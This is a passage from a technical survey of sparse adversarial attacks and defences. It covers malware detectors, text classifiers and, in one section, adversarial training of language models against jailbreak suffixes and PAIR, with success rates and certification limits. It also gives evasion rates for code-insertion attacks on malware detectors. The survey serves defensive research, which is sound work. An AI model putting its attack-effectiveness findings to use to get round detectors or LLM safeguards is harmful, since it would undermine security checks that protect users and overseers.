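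In the competition, Sec-SVM caught about 15% of malware after 25 flips, while the ordinary Drebin detector caught less than 1%. Sec-SVM did much worse against attackers who could add more code. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks that insert code fragments from benign apps. The attackers had 20 queries per app and could practise on a similar detector trained on other data. Inserting fragments at random evaded an ordinary SVM 74.2% of the time and Sec-SVM 54.3%. A greedy attack that ranked the fragments by their effect on the practice detector evaded them 99.1% and 98.7% of the time. Limiting the weights therefore gives almost no protection against an attacker who chooses well and can make many flips.

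### Training on flipped inputs

Instead of limiting the weights, defenders of neural networks usually train them on attacked inputs. This is called adversarial training, and its goal is

minimise over the model's parameters: the average of max L(f(x′), y), where ‖x′ − x‖₀ ≤ k and x′ ∈ S(x)

The inner maximization in adversarial training is the fixed-budget attack problem. Solving it exactly for every training app would take too long, so practical methods approximate it.

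Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues adapted a fast method from image research to binary features for DeepTrust. It works as follows:

1. Apply the current flips to a batch of training apps, and update the network to classify the changed apps correctly.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss for each feature, and select the k features with the largest gradients in size among those that the rules allow to change.
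3. Move each selected feature in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If more than k features now differ from the original, undo flips at random until k remain.
5. Repeat these steps m times on the same batch, then move on to the next.

Suppose a malicious app is (1, 0, 0, 1), k is 1, and the gradients are 0.1, 0.7, −0.4 and −0.2. Adding the second feature should raise the loss most, so the network next trains on (1, 1, 0, 1), still labelled malicious. This teaches the network to give less weight to the second feature as a sign that an app is harmless.

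Choosing features by gradient produced more robust networks than choosing them at random. But some networks trained with k at 75 or 100 and ten repeats per batch caught less than half of the unaltered malware. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues think learning was harder because the heavily changed vectors no longer resembled real apps.

### DeepTrust's cascade

DeepTrust combines a strongly trained network (k = 100, ten repeats) with a weakly trained one (k = 75, two repeats). The strong network also learns from softened labels, which average an app's original label with a random forest's score. For example, a malicious app (label 1) that the forest scores at 0.6 gets a target of 0.8.

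The system first scores each app with the strong network and flags it if the score is at least 0.78. Otherwise, it scores the app with the weak network and flags it at 0.5 or higher. If the weak network's score is below 0.5, an anomaly detector trained on benign apps determines whether the system accepts the app as benign. If not, the system goes back to the strong network's score, now with a threshold of 0.5.

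Averaging the two networks' scores would be easier to exploit. If an attacker has lowered the strong network's score to 0.7 and the weak network's to 0.2, the average is 0.45 and the app gets through. In a cascade without the anomaly detector, the system would use the strong network's 0.7 and flag the app.

Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues tested such a cascade, with an ordinary network as the second model and a first threshold of 0.75. These are the detection rates with the first network trained using k = 75 or k = 100 and two repeats.

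| Detector | False-positive rate | No attack | 25 flips | 50 flips | 100 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.38% | 75.44% | 15.28% | 11.36% | 5.20% |
| Trained with k = 75 | 1.06% | 81.36% | 31.36% | 17.28% | 10.00% |
| Cascade, k = 75 | 1.66% | 84.96% | 40.08% | 19.52% | 10.56% |
| Average, k = 75 | 0.52% | 79.60% | 21.28% | 14.00% | 5.76% |
| Trained with k = 100 | 1.56% | 84.24% | 37.68% | 17.60% | 9.60% |
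| Cascade, k = 100 | 1.20% | 82.24% | 37.12% | 21.12% | 10.40% |
| Average, k = 100 | 0.42% | 77.52% | 21.68% | 13.84% | 6.72% |

This cascade flags an app exactly when at least one of its two networks scores it 0.5 or higher, so evading it takes at least as many flips as evading the harder of the two. It also can't catch less unaltered malware than its first network alone, yet the k = 100 cascade appears to catch 82.24%, compared with 84.24% for its first network. The two cascade rows may be in the wrong order, since swapping them removes the conflict and each cascade then does better than its first network at every budget.

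Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues attribute the gain to combining networks with dissimilar internal representations. As evidence, they note that the cascade with the highest detection rate at 25 flips used the network whose scores were least correlated with the ordinary network's. Swapping the rows would remove that evidence.

Some of the improvement may also come from flagging more apps of every kind. Adversarial training raised the false-positive rate from 0.38% to between 1.06% and 1.56%, and the averaged detectors had fewer false positives and lower detection rates. In the competition, DeepTrust's weak network, used alone, flagged 0.44% of benign apps, the same share as Sec-SVM, so the two can be compared more fairly. The network caught 17.04% of malware at 25 flips and 4.32% at 100, compared with 14.96% and 5.44% for Sec-SVM. At that false-positive rate, this mild adversarial training was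 about as effective as limiting the weights of a linear detector.

### Do the training examples have to be realistic?

Adversarial training needs many attacked examples, and realistic ones can be slow to produce. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) report that modifying a real Windows malware file took 45 seconds on average, while changing a feature vector without regard to feasibility took 0.002 seconds. They tested whether training on the faster, unrealistic examples protects models against realistic attacks on text, network traffic and malware.

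For text, they trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on either misspelled words (from DeepWordBug) or synonym replacements (from TextFooler). They then attacked each model with TextFooler and with PWWS, another synonym attack. The table shows the accuracy under attack.

| Texts | Attack | No hardening | Trained on misspellings | Trained on synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | TextFooler | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
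| Film-review sentences | PWWS | 12.2% | 19.6% | 27.5% |
| Offensive tweets | TextFooler | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| Offensive tweets | PWWS | 18.5% | 28.0% | 45.0% |
| News | TextFooler | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| News | PWWS | 32.4% | 39.9% | 45.7% |

Training on misspellings helped in every case, but training on synonyms helped more. Increasing the misspelling training from five passes through the data to 20 did not close the gap. Even the best models misclassified more than half of the attacked texts. The synonym examples were not especially realistic, since people in Morris and colleagues' study often disagreed that TextFooler preserved the meaning. The results may show only that it helps to train on the same kind of change that the attacker will use.

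Training on records that all broke the rules of real network traffic raised botnet detectors' accuracy against FENCE, a realistic attack, to 100% on all three datasets, from 0% on one of them. The attack used in training and FENCE changed the records in nearly the same direction, which probably explains the protection. The 100% may overstate that protection, because FENCE follows gradients, and Simonetto and colleagues' botnet detectors resisted a gradient attack but were still vulnerable to a genetic search.

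On malware, training on unrealistic examples gave little or no protection. These examples moved the feature vectors much less than the realistic attack did, and in different directions. Together, the three cases suggest that training examples have to resemble what the attacker will do, but don't have to be realistic.

### Variety among realistic examples

Even training on realistic examples can leave large gaps in a detector's defenses. McFadden and colleagues compared two sets of training examples, both made by inserting the same benign code fragments. One set came from a greedy attack, which adds the most effective fragment at each step. The other came from REPLICANT, an attack that learns by trial and error which fragments to add. For each of seven detectors, they ran 15 rounds of attacking the detector, adding the successful variants to its training data, and retraining it. They then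 attacked the retrained detectors with full access to their scores.

| Attack | Success after training on greedy examples | Success after training on REPLICANT examples |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 35.6% | 16.3% |
| REPLICANT | 62.4% | 9.9% |

McFadden and colleagues attribute the difference to more varied training examples. The greedy attack keeps choosing from a small group of fragments, while REPLICANT produces many different variants as it learns, and the training data include every successful variant. The advantage did not hold on HCC, a neural detector, where the greedy attack succeeded 51.2% of the time after REPLICANT training, compared with 46.6% after greedy training.

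The hardening made the detectors less accurate on unaltered apps. In the first month of testing, the average F1 score fell from 80.4 to 74.8, and Sec-SVM's fell from 78.7 to 60.8. F1 combines the detection rate with the share of flagged apps that are malicious.

The protection also depended heavily on which fragments the attacker had, because the detectors had learned to resist particular additions rather than additions in general. When McFadden and colleagues trained the detectors with only half the fragments and gave the attacker the same half, REPLICANT succeeded 8.7% of the time. When the attacker had all the fragments, the success rate was 91.3%.

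Routine updates can also weaken hardened detectors. Retraining them each month on 400 new apps raised the average attack success rate from 0.1% to 19.4% against an attacker who didn't change strategy. Adding attacked versions of the new malware to each update kept the rate at 0.6%, though an attacker who adapted might do better.

### Tokens and embeddings in language models

For language models, adversarial training usually means teaching the model to refuse a harmful request even when an attacker has added tokens designed to obtain an answer. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, minimise

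α × (loss for refusing attacked requests) + (1 − α) × (loss for answering ordinary requests)

The second term helps the model stay useful on ordinary requests. Most of the extra work is finding the added tokens, which requires a slow discrete search. Several earlier studies instead changed the embeddings directly during training, because searching over continuous values takes less computation.

The two kinds of training cover different attacks. As with text classifiers, training on small shifts of the embeddings leaves out replacement tokens that are farther away. Allowing larger shifts would include those tokens, but also many vectors that match no token and that an attacker who can only type text can't use. Fort's experiments suggest that an attacker can control far more output with such vectors than with tokens, so training against them may prepare the model for a much stronger attacker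 than it will face. Fu and colleagues trained only on tokens, so their results don't show which method protects better.

Their main question was whether training on short suffixes (tokens added to the end of a prompt) protects against longer ones. They proved an upper bound on the error of a simplified transformer in which suffix length matters mainly through the term

N² × M_test² / M_train⁴

where N is the length of the original prompt, M_train is the suffix length in training, and M_test is the length in the attack. If the training length doubles, the attack length can quadruple without raising this term. Training on 20 tokens instead of 10 would thus compensate for an attack with 120 tokens instead of 30. The theorem describes how the lengths scale, not how many training tokens are enough. It also concerns a one-layer model that predicts numbers, and an attacker who shifts vectors by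 a limited distance instead of choosing tokens.

Fu and colleagues then trained five open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens and attacked them with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced attack success by at least 30% in every experiment, including those with 120-token attacks. This training took about 12 to 14 hours, compared with 18 to 20 hours for training on 50-token suffixes.

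When training and testing used the same attack, the success rate rose with √M_test / M_train on all five models, with correlations above 0.7. This agrees with the theory but doesn't confirm the square root, because other formulas that rise with M_test and fall with M_train might fit just as well. With other suffix attacks, the relationship was weak or absent on some models, partly because two of the attacks almost never succeeded after training.

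Training on longer suffixes didn't give better protection against PAIR, an attack that uses another language model to write the prompts. PAIR succeeded against Vicuna-7B 84% of the time before training, 42% after training on 20-token suffixes, and 55% after training on 50-token suffixes. Again, training on one kind of attack gave only partial protection against another.

### What extra flips cost an attacker

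Critics often object that stronger attacks later break defences based on training, as sigma-binary broke PAD-SMA. But an attack can still have a high success rate when training has increased the number of flips it needs, and defenders reply that each extra flip makes the attack harder to carry out.

Melis and colleagues give reasons to take this reply seriously for malware. An attacker can easily add features in code that never runs, but a defender can remove such code before classification. The attacker then has to change code that does run, without breaking the app or giving it unwanted behaviour. This gets harder as the attacker adds more features.

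Raising the minimum number of flips helps less when a single edit causes many flips. If each code fragment adds 15 useful features, a defence that raises the minimum from four flips to 30 only forces the attacker to insert two fragments instead of one. The attacker also doesn't have to repeat the whole search for every app. REPLICANT learns its strategy once, then applies it to new malware and detectors. Across all combinations of practice and target detectors, it evaded detection 78.8% of the time, using an average of 7.4 queries per app.

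Needing more flips may be even less of an obstacle when the target is a chatbot. An attacker who writes the whole prompt can paste 120 tokens as easily as 20, so the only extra effort is in searching for tokens that work.

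## Can a model be guaranteed to withstand a given number of flips?

Some models can be guaranteed to withstand a given number of flips for some kinds of change. The guarantee is called a certificate, and it is a proof that no change of up to that many flips alters the prediction for a given input. A certificate also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, whereas adversarial training only makes known attacks harder.

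Attacks give an upper bound on the minimum number of flips, and certificates give a lower bound. If the best known attack on an app takes seven flips and a certificate covers four, the minimum is five, six or seven. Exact search can find the minimum itself. When Kantchelian and colleagues' solver proves that fooling a tree ensemble takes at least seven flips, it also certifies the prediction for six. Exact search is usually too slow for large neural networks, so defenders build models whose robustness is easier to prove.

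A certificate for r flips guarantees that changing up to r features won't change the prediction, but the prediction may still be wrong. For example, a detector that flags every app as malware would have a certificate for any number of flips. Researchers therefore often report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate for at least r flips.

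### Monotone classifiers

Suppose a detector gives an app with the feature set S a score f(S) and flags it if the score is at least t. The detector is monotone if

f(S ∪ A) ≥ f(S) for every set A of added features

If the detector flags the original app, then f(S) ≥ t. After the attacker adds a set of features A, f(S ∪ A) ≥ f(S) ≥ t, so the detector still flags the app no matter how many features A contains.

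The same inequality prevents the detector from using evidence that an app is harmless. Suppose a malicious app sends text messages and reads the contact list, and a legitimate messaging app does both but also contains a well-known backup library. An ordinary detector can learn that the library is a good sign, but a monotone one must score the messaging app at least as high as the malware. It either flags both or misses the malware. Herzog and colleagues report that this problem affects 32% of malware when the detector uses 10,000 features, 14% with 100,000, and 3% when it uses every string in the app. With more features, a harmless app is less likely to have everything the malware has.

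A linear detector is monotone if none of its weights is negative. A neural network is monotone if no layer has negative weights. Constraining only the last layer does not help, because added features can still lower the values that reach it. When Herzog and colleagues constrained only the last layer of DeepDrebin, the white-box attack still succeeded every time.

MalSets needs only one constrained layer. A general text encoder turns each string from the app into a vector, so MalSets can also process strings that never appeared in training. A small network converts each vector into 200 numbers, and MalSets keeps the largest value across all strings in each of the 200 positions. The last layer multiplies these maxima by non-negative weights and adds them up.

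Suppose there are two positions and an app has two features, with values (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.7), so the maxima are (0.9, 0.7). Adding a feature with values (0.1, 0.2) changes neither maximum, and adding one with (0.3, 0.8) raises the second to 0.8. Adding a feature can never lower a maximum, and the last layer never lowers the score when a maximum rises. The network that produces the 200 numbers can therefore have negative weights without breaking the guarantee.

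### What the monotone guarantee costs

Herzog and colleagues tested MalSets on 224,965 Google Play apps from 2021 to 2024. They trained each detector on the first year and updated it every month with labels for 400 new apps. None of their five attacks (two random, two based on queries and one white-box) got any app past a monotone detector. The white-box attack succeeded at least 95.7% of the time against every other published detector they tested except RAMDA, against which it succeeded 64.4% of the time.

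The zero follows from the proof, so the experiment mainly checks that the software implements it correctly. The accuracy on unmodified apps is more informative.

| Detector | F1, unconstrained | F1, monotone | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (Drebin) | 30.5 | 23.6 | 22.8% |
| Boosted trees | 38.1 | 23.9 | 37.2% |
| Neural network (DeepDrebin) | 37.5 | 13.1 | 64.9% |
| MalSets | 48.1 | 38.4 | 20.2% |

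Making MalSets monotonic lowers its F1 score by a fifth, but it still scores slightly higher than the ordinary DeepDrebin. A version limited to 10,000 strings lost less, 18.4%, but its final score was lower, at 35.0. Reading every string therefore makes the detector more accurate but doesn't reduce the share of F1 lost to monotonicity.

Without the constraint, MalSets had an F1 score of 48.1 on unmodified apps but only 2.3 under the white-box attack. The gap between the constrained and unconstrained versions under attack is smaller if the detector can learn from attacked apps. When the attacker modified all the malware and some of it reached the analysts who label apps each month, the unconstrained version scored 36.7 and the constrained version scored 38.4. The unconstrained version's score fell to 30.3 when the attacker pushed each app far enough past the decision boundary to keep it from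 being selected for labelling. A defender who can label attacked apps quickly may therefore sometimes gain little from the guarantee, and would lose about ten points of F1 when there is no attack.

The guarantee doesn't cover the removal of features. Because adding a feature can never lower the score, removing one can never raise it and may lower it. Herzog and colleagues describe the removal of malicious features from a working app as an open problem. Removing harmless features may also lower the score. A removal leaves the score unchanged if the feature supplies none of the maxima that count, but a feature that is common in harmless apps may still supply one. Monotonicity therefore doesn't make MalSets robust to the removal of harmless features, although Herzog and colleagues say it does. Obfuscation has the same effect as removal, because it disguises a string so that the extractor no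 longer finds it.

### Voting on masked copies

A defender who expects both additions and removals can use randomised ablation, which *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) developed for images. The method makes many copies of an input with d features. Each copy keeps k randomly chosen features and replaces the rest with a symbol for "missing", which must differ from 0 because 0 is a real value. A model trained on such copies classifies each one, and the most common answer becomes the prediction.

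The attacker can change r features but does not control which ones a copy keeps. If a copy keeps none of the changed features, it is identical to the same copy of the original input and gets the same vote. With d = 100, k = 10 and r = 3, the first changed feature is outside the ten kept positions with probability 90/100. Given that, the second is outside with probability 89/99, and the third with 88/98. The share of copies that the attack can affect is therefore

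Δ = 1 − (90/100 × 89/99 × 88/98) ≈ 0.27

In general, if C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n,

Δ = 1 − C(d − r, k) / C(d, k)

In the worst case, every affected copy switches its vote away from the winning class. With two classes, the prediction is safe if the winning class still has more than 50% of the vote after losing Δ, so it needs more than about 77% of the original vote.

| Changed features (r) | Copies the attack can affect | Share of votes needed |
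|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| 3 | 27.3% | 77.3% |
| 5 | 41.6% | 91.6% |
| 6 | 47.8% | 97.8% |
| 7 | 53.3% | Impossible |

Here, even a unanimous vote can certify at most six changes. Keeping only five features per copy raises the limit to 12, but each copy then contains less information, so the model makes more mistakes. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, the vote was about 97% accurate with 45 pixels per copy and about 32% with five. With 45 pixels, the median certificate covered eight changed pixels.

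There are about 17 trillion ways to keep ten features out of 100, so a defender has to estimate the vote from a sample. Suppose 79% of the sampled copies vote "malicious" and certifying the app requires at least 77.3%. With 1,000 copies, the defender can be 99% confident only that the true share is above about 76%, which is not enough. With 10,000 copies, that lower limit rises to about 78%, which is enough to certify the app with 99% confidence. A larger sample can make the chance of error very small but never zero.

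The certificate doesn't depend on the model's internals, so it must hold even for the most vulnerable model that could have produced the same votes. Real models are usually harder to fool. Levine and Feizi report that attacks on their smoothed MNIST classifier had to change a median of about 31 pixels, far more than the eight they could certify.

### Different noise for ones and zeros

Android feature vectors are mostly zeros, which makes random masking wasteful. If an app has 50 features out of a possible 10,000, a copy that keeps a random 10% of the positions contains about five of those features and 995 zeros.

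Another way to make random copies is to flip values instead of hiding them. More flipping generally allows larger certificates, because it makes the copies of two similar inputs harder to tell apart. But if every value has a 1% chance of flipping, a copy of this app gains about 100 false features and loses at most one or two of its own. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020) describes a similar problem in a network of 2,810 nodes, where a 1% flip rate would add about 28 random links per node, although the average node has only six.

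They therefore use separate flip rates for ones and zeros. With a rate of 60% for ones and 0.1% for zeros, a copy of the app would keep about 20 of its 50 features and gain about ten false features. A model could still learn from such a copy.

Bojchevski and colleagues tested this on a model that classifies the nodes of a network using each node's links and its sparse vector of yes/no features. The table shows the average number of features per node that an attacker could add or remove without changing the prediction, with additions and removals counted separately.

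| How the copies are made | Certified additions | Certified removals |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a random 20% of values | 2.01 | 2.01 |
| Flip every value with probability 10% | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| Flip zeros with probability 1%, ones with 60% | 3.38 | 9.99 |
| Flip zeros with probability 1%, ones with 80% | 4.94 | 12.65 |
| Never flip zeros, flip ones with probability 80% | 2.14 | 18.66 |

The last row shows most clearly why additions are harder to certify. If the copies only ever lose features, a changed input looks like the original only when the copy has lost every added feature. For r additions this happens with probability 0.8ʳ, so the winning class keeps at least 0.8ʳ of its share p, and the certificate requires

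0.8ʳ × p > 0.5

Even if p is 99%, this fails at r = 4. Removals are different because many copies of the original have already lost the same features. In that case, the condition is

1 − p < 0.5 × 0.8ʳ

With the same 99% of the vote, it holds for up to 17 removals. A detector built this way would be much better protected against removed features than added ones, although most malware studies assume the attacker can only add features.

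Bojchevski and colleagues also made the calculation practical for large inputs. On ImageNet, their method calculated certificates in 2.5 milliseconds, compared with four days for an earlier method, excluding the time to run the model on the copies. In *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing*, Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues (2023) combine the two kinds of randomness by choosing some parts of the input at random, then adding noise only to those. This suits defending against an attacker who controls a few nodes of a network and can change each only to a limited extent.

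### Giving each feature to one model

A defender can also avoid random copies. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) presents feature partition aggregation, which divides the features among several small models so that each feature belongs to exactly one model. Each model learns only from its own features, and the models then vote.

A changed feature can therefore change at most one vote. If 25 models vote 18 to 7 for "malicious", the lead is 11. Each switched vote reduces the lead by two, so five changed features leave the result at 13 to 12 at worst, and a sixth could reverse it. Leaving ties aside, the number of certified flips is half the lead, rounded down.

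With three or more classes, votes for the less popular ones are wasted. If the vote is 12, 9 and 4, the lead of three certifies only one flip. Hammoudeh and Lowd also use a run-off in which every model chooses between the top two classes. If the four models that voted for the third class all prefer the leader, the run-off result is 16 to 9, and the guarantee can rise to three flips.

The same proof covers changes to the training data. Suppose each field in a table comes from a different sensor and an attacker controls one of them. The attacker can falsify that field in every training record and in the record to be classified. This still affects only one model, and the field counts as a single change. By contrast, a randomised ablation certificate assumes that nobody has tampered with the training data.

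Partition aggregation also gave larger certificates than randomised ablation in Hammoudeh and Lowd's tests, with little or no loss of accuracy on the image tasks. The median certificate rose from 10 to 13 pixels on CIFAR-10 and from 10 to 12 on MNIST. It rose from one field to four on Weather and from one to three on Ames, two tables used to predict a number instead of a class. Certification was up to 3,000 times faster, because ablation can need as many as 100,000 copies of each input.

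The method should work best when many separate groups of features each contain enough information to classify the input. All the one-hot coordinates of a field have to go to the same model, otherwise one change of category could affect two votes. A table with ten fields therefore allows at most ten models, and even a unanimous vote can certify no more than five changed fields. Sparse malware vectors are likely to be difficult because each model receives few of an app's features. If 10,000 features are split among 25 models, an app that has 50 of them gives each model only two on average. The models also cannot learn from combinations of features that are in different groups.

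### Certificates for word substitutions

For text, a guarantee can make use of the limited choice of replacements. Jia and colleagues allow any number of words to be replaced from fixed lists, and they train classifiers with interval bound propagation. This method calculates a range containing every value a word's replacements could produce, then carries the ranges through the network.

Suppose a simple classifier adds up one number per word and calls a review negative if the total is below 0.

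| Original word | Permitted words and their values | Range |
|---|---|---|
| dull | dull −0.8, slow −0.5, tedious −0.9 | −0.9 to −0.5 |
| predictable | predictable −0.6, foreseeable −0.1, unsurprising −0.3 | −0.6 to −0.1 |

The total must lie between −1.5 and −0.6, so all nine versions are negative. The calculation uses two numbers per word however many combinations there are, so it can cover every permitted version of a long review.

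In a deeper network, the computed ranges can become much wider than the true range of values the network can produce. Suppose two units copy the value for "dull" and a third subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but the method treats the two units as independent and gives a range from −0.4 to 0.4. After several layers, the range for the final score may include both answers even if no substitution changes the prediction. Certified training minimises the loss at the worst end of the range, which trains the network to classify correctly and keep its ranges narrow.

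The guarantee covers only the replacements on the lists, so an attacker can still use a valid synonym that a list leaves out, as well as misspellings, insertions and deletions. A list can also include replacements that change the meaning. If it allows "baffling" to replace "riveting", the model has to give the same answer for reviews that mean different things.

### Certificates for edit distance

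Two recent methods cover insertions and deletions as well as replacements. The first limits how quickly a classifier's scores can change. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) requires the true class to keep the highest score for every text within k character edits. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, explains how the method, LipsLev, achieves this for convolutional text classifiers. It works out how much each layer can amplify an edit and divides the layer's output by that amount. One edit can then change the lead of the winning class by at most 1:

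change in the lead ≤ number of character edits

A lead of 3.5 therefore certifies three edits. The guarantee is certain and needs no random copies, but it requires working out a limit for every type of layer in the network.

The second method, from *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025), works with any classifier. It deletes tokens at random from many copies of a text and takes a vote of the classifier's predictions on them. Random deletion can also protect against replacements and insertions, because two similar texts can become identical once the tokens that differ are deleted.

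Suppose each token disappears with probability q and the attacker replaces r tokens. All the replaced positions disappear with probability qʳ, and the resulting copies are the same for both texts. By the same argument as for randomised ablation, the winning class needs a share of more than

1.5 − qʳ

If q is 0.5, certifying robustness to even one replacement would require more than 100% of the vote, so deleting half the tokens cannot certify robustness to any replacements. If q is 0.9, certification requires 60% of the vote for one replacement and about 97% for six.

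Such heavy deletion is workable only for long texts. Deleting 90% of an 885-word news article leaves about 88 words, which may be enough to identify the topic, but an eight-word sentence is usually left with one word or none. Huang and colleagues therefore let the deletion rate depend on the length of the text. This makes the proof harder, because an attacker who inserts or deletes tokens also changes the rate.

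On four language tasks, the new certificates covered up to 30 orders of magnitude more texts than earlier ones in the median case, with little or no loss of accuracy on unaltered text. For a 200-token text and a 50,000-token vocabulary, that could mean only about five extra edits, because each additional replacement typically multiplies the number of possible texts by a few million.

### Larger language models

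Voting methods need only the model's answers, so in principle a defender can apply them to a large language model that classifies text. This is difficult because one certified answer takes thousands of runs and an attacker can add many tokens.

For r inserted tokens and a fixed deletion rate q, the condition is qʳ × p > 0.5, as it was for added features. Howe and colleagues' attack adds ten tokens to a text. Certifying a classifier against it requires q to exceed 93.3%, which leaves about 14 words of an average IMDB review. For a 20-token suffix, q has to exceed 96.6%, which leaves three or four tokens of a 100-token prompt, too few for most harmful requests to be recognisable.

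A vote also requires answers that the defender can count. Counting is simple for a filter that labels prompts as harmful or harmless, but much harder for a model that writes paragraphs, since two copies of the same prompt may produce the same answer in different words.

### Comparing the guarantees

| Method | Changes covered | Certified flips | What the defender gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalSets | Additions only | Any number | 20.2% of the F1 score |
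| Randomised ablation | Any change to the features | Median of 8 pixels on MNIST | Some accuracy, many runs per input |
| Sparsity-aware smoothing | Additions and removals | Averages of 4.94 additions or 12.65 removals on one network | Up to a million runs per input |
| Partition aggregation | Any change, including to training data | Medians of 4 and 3 fields on two tables | Combinations of features in different groups |
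| Interval training | Words on fixed lists | Any number | Certificates for inputs whose ranges are too wide |
| LipsLev | Character edits | The winning class's lead, rounded down | Free choice of network |
| AdaptDel | Token edits | Depends on the vote and the text's length | Most of the tokens in each copy |

These numbers are not a ranking of the methods, because they come from different data and cover different attackers. The two methods that allow any number of flips restrict the kind of flip. The others allow almost any value at a changed position but certify robustness to only a few changes. On tables, the medians of three and four fields are close to the number of fields CaFA changed in successful attacks, though on different data.

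Feasibility rules can only raise the number of flips an attacker needs, so a certificate that ignores them may understate how safe a model is. For example, if every useful change forces a second change, a model certified for three changed fields may also withstand four.

Inserting one code fragment into malware can add several features as side effects, so a certificate for five additions may not cover even one insertion. The monotone guarantee holds for any number of additions, but it no longer applies once the attacker removes a feature. A defender might flag an app if either a monotone detector or a smoothed one flags it. If both flag the original app, the monotone detector covers any attack that only adds features, and the smoothed one covers a small number of removals. Neither guarantee would cover an attack that combines many additions with a single removal, and the combined system would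 have the false alarms of both detectors.
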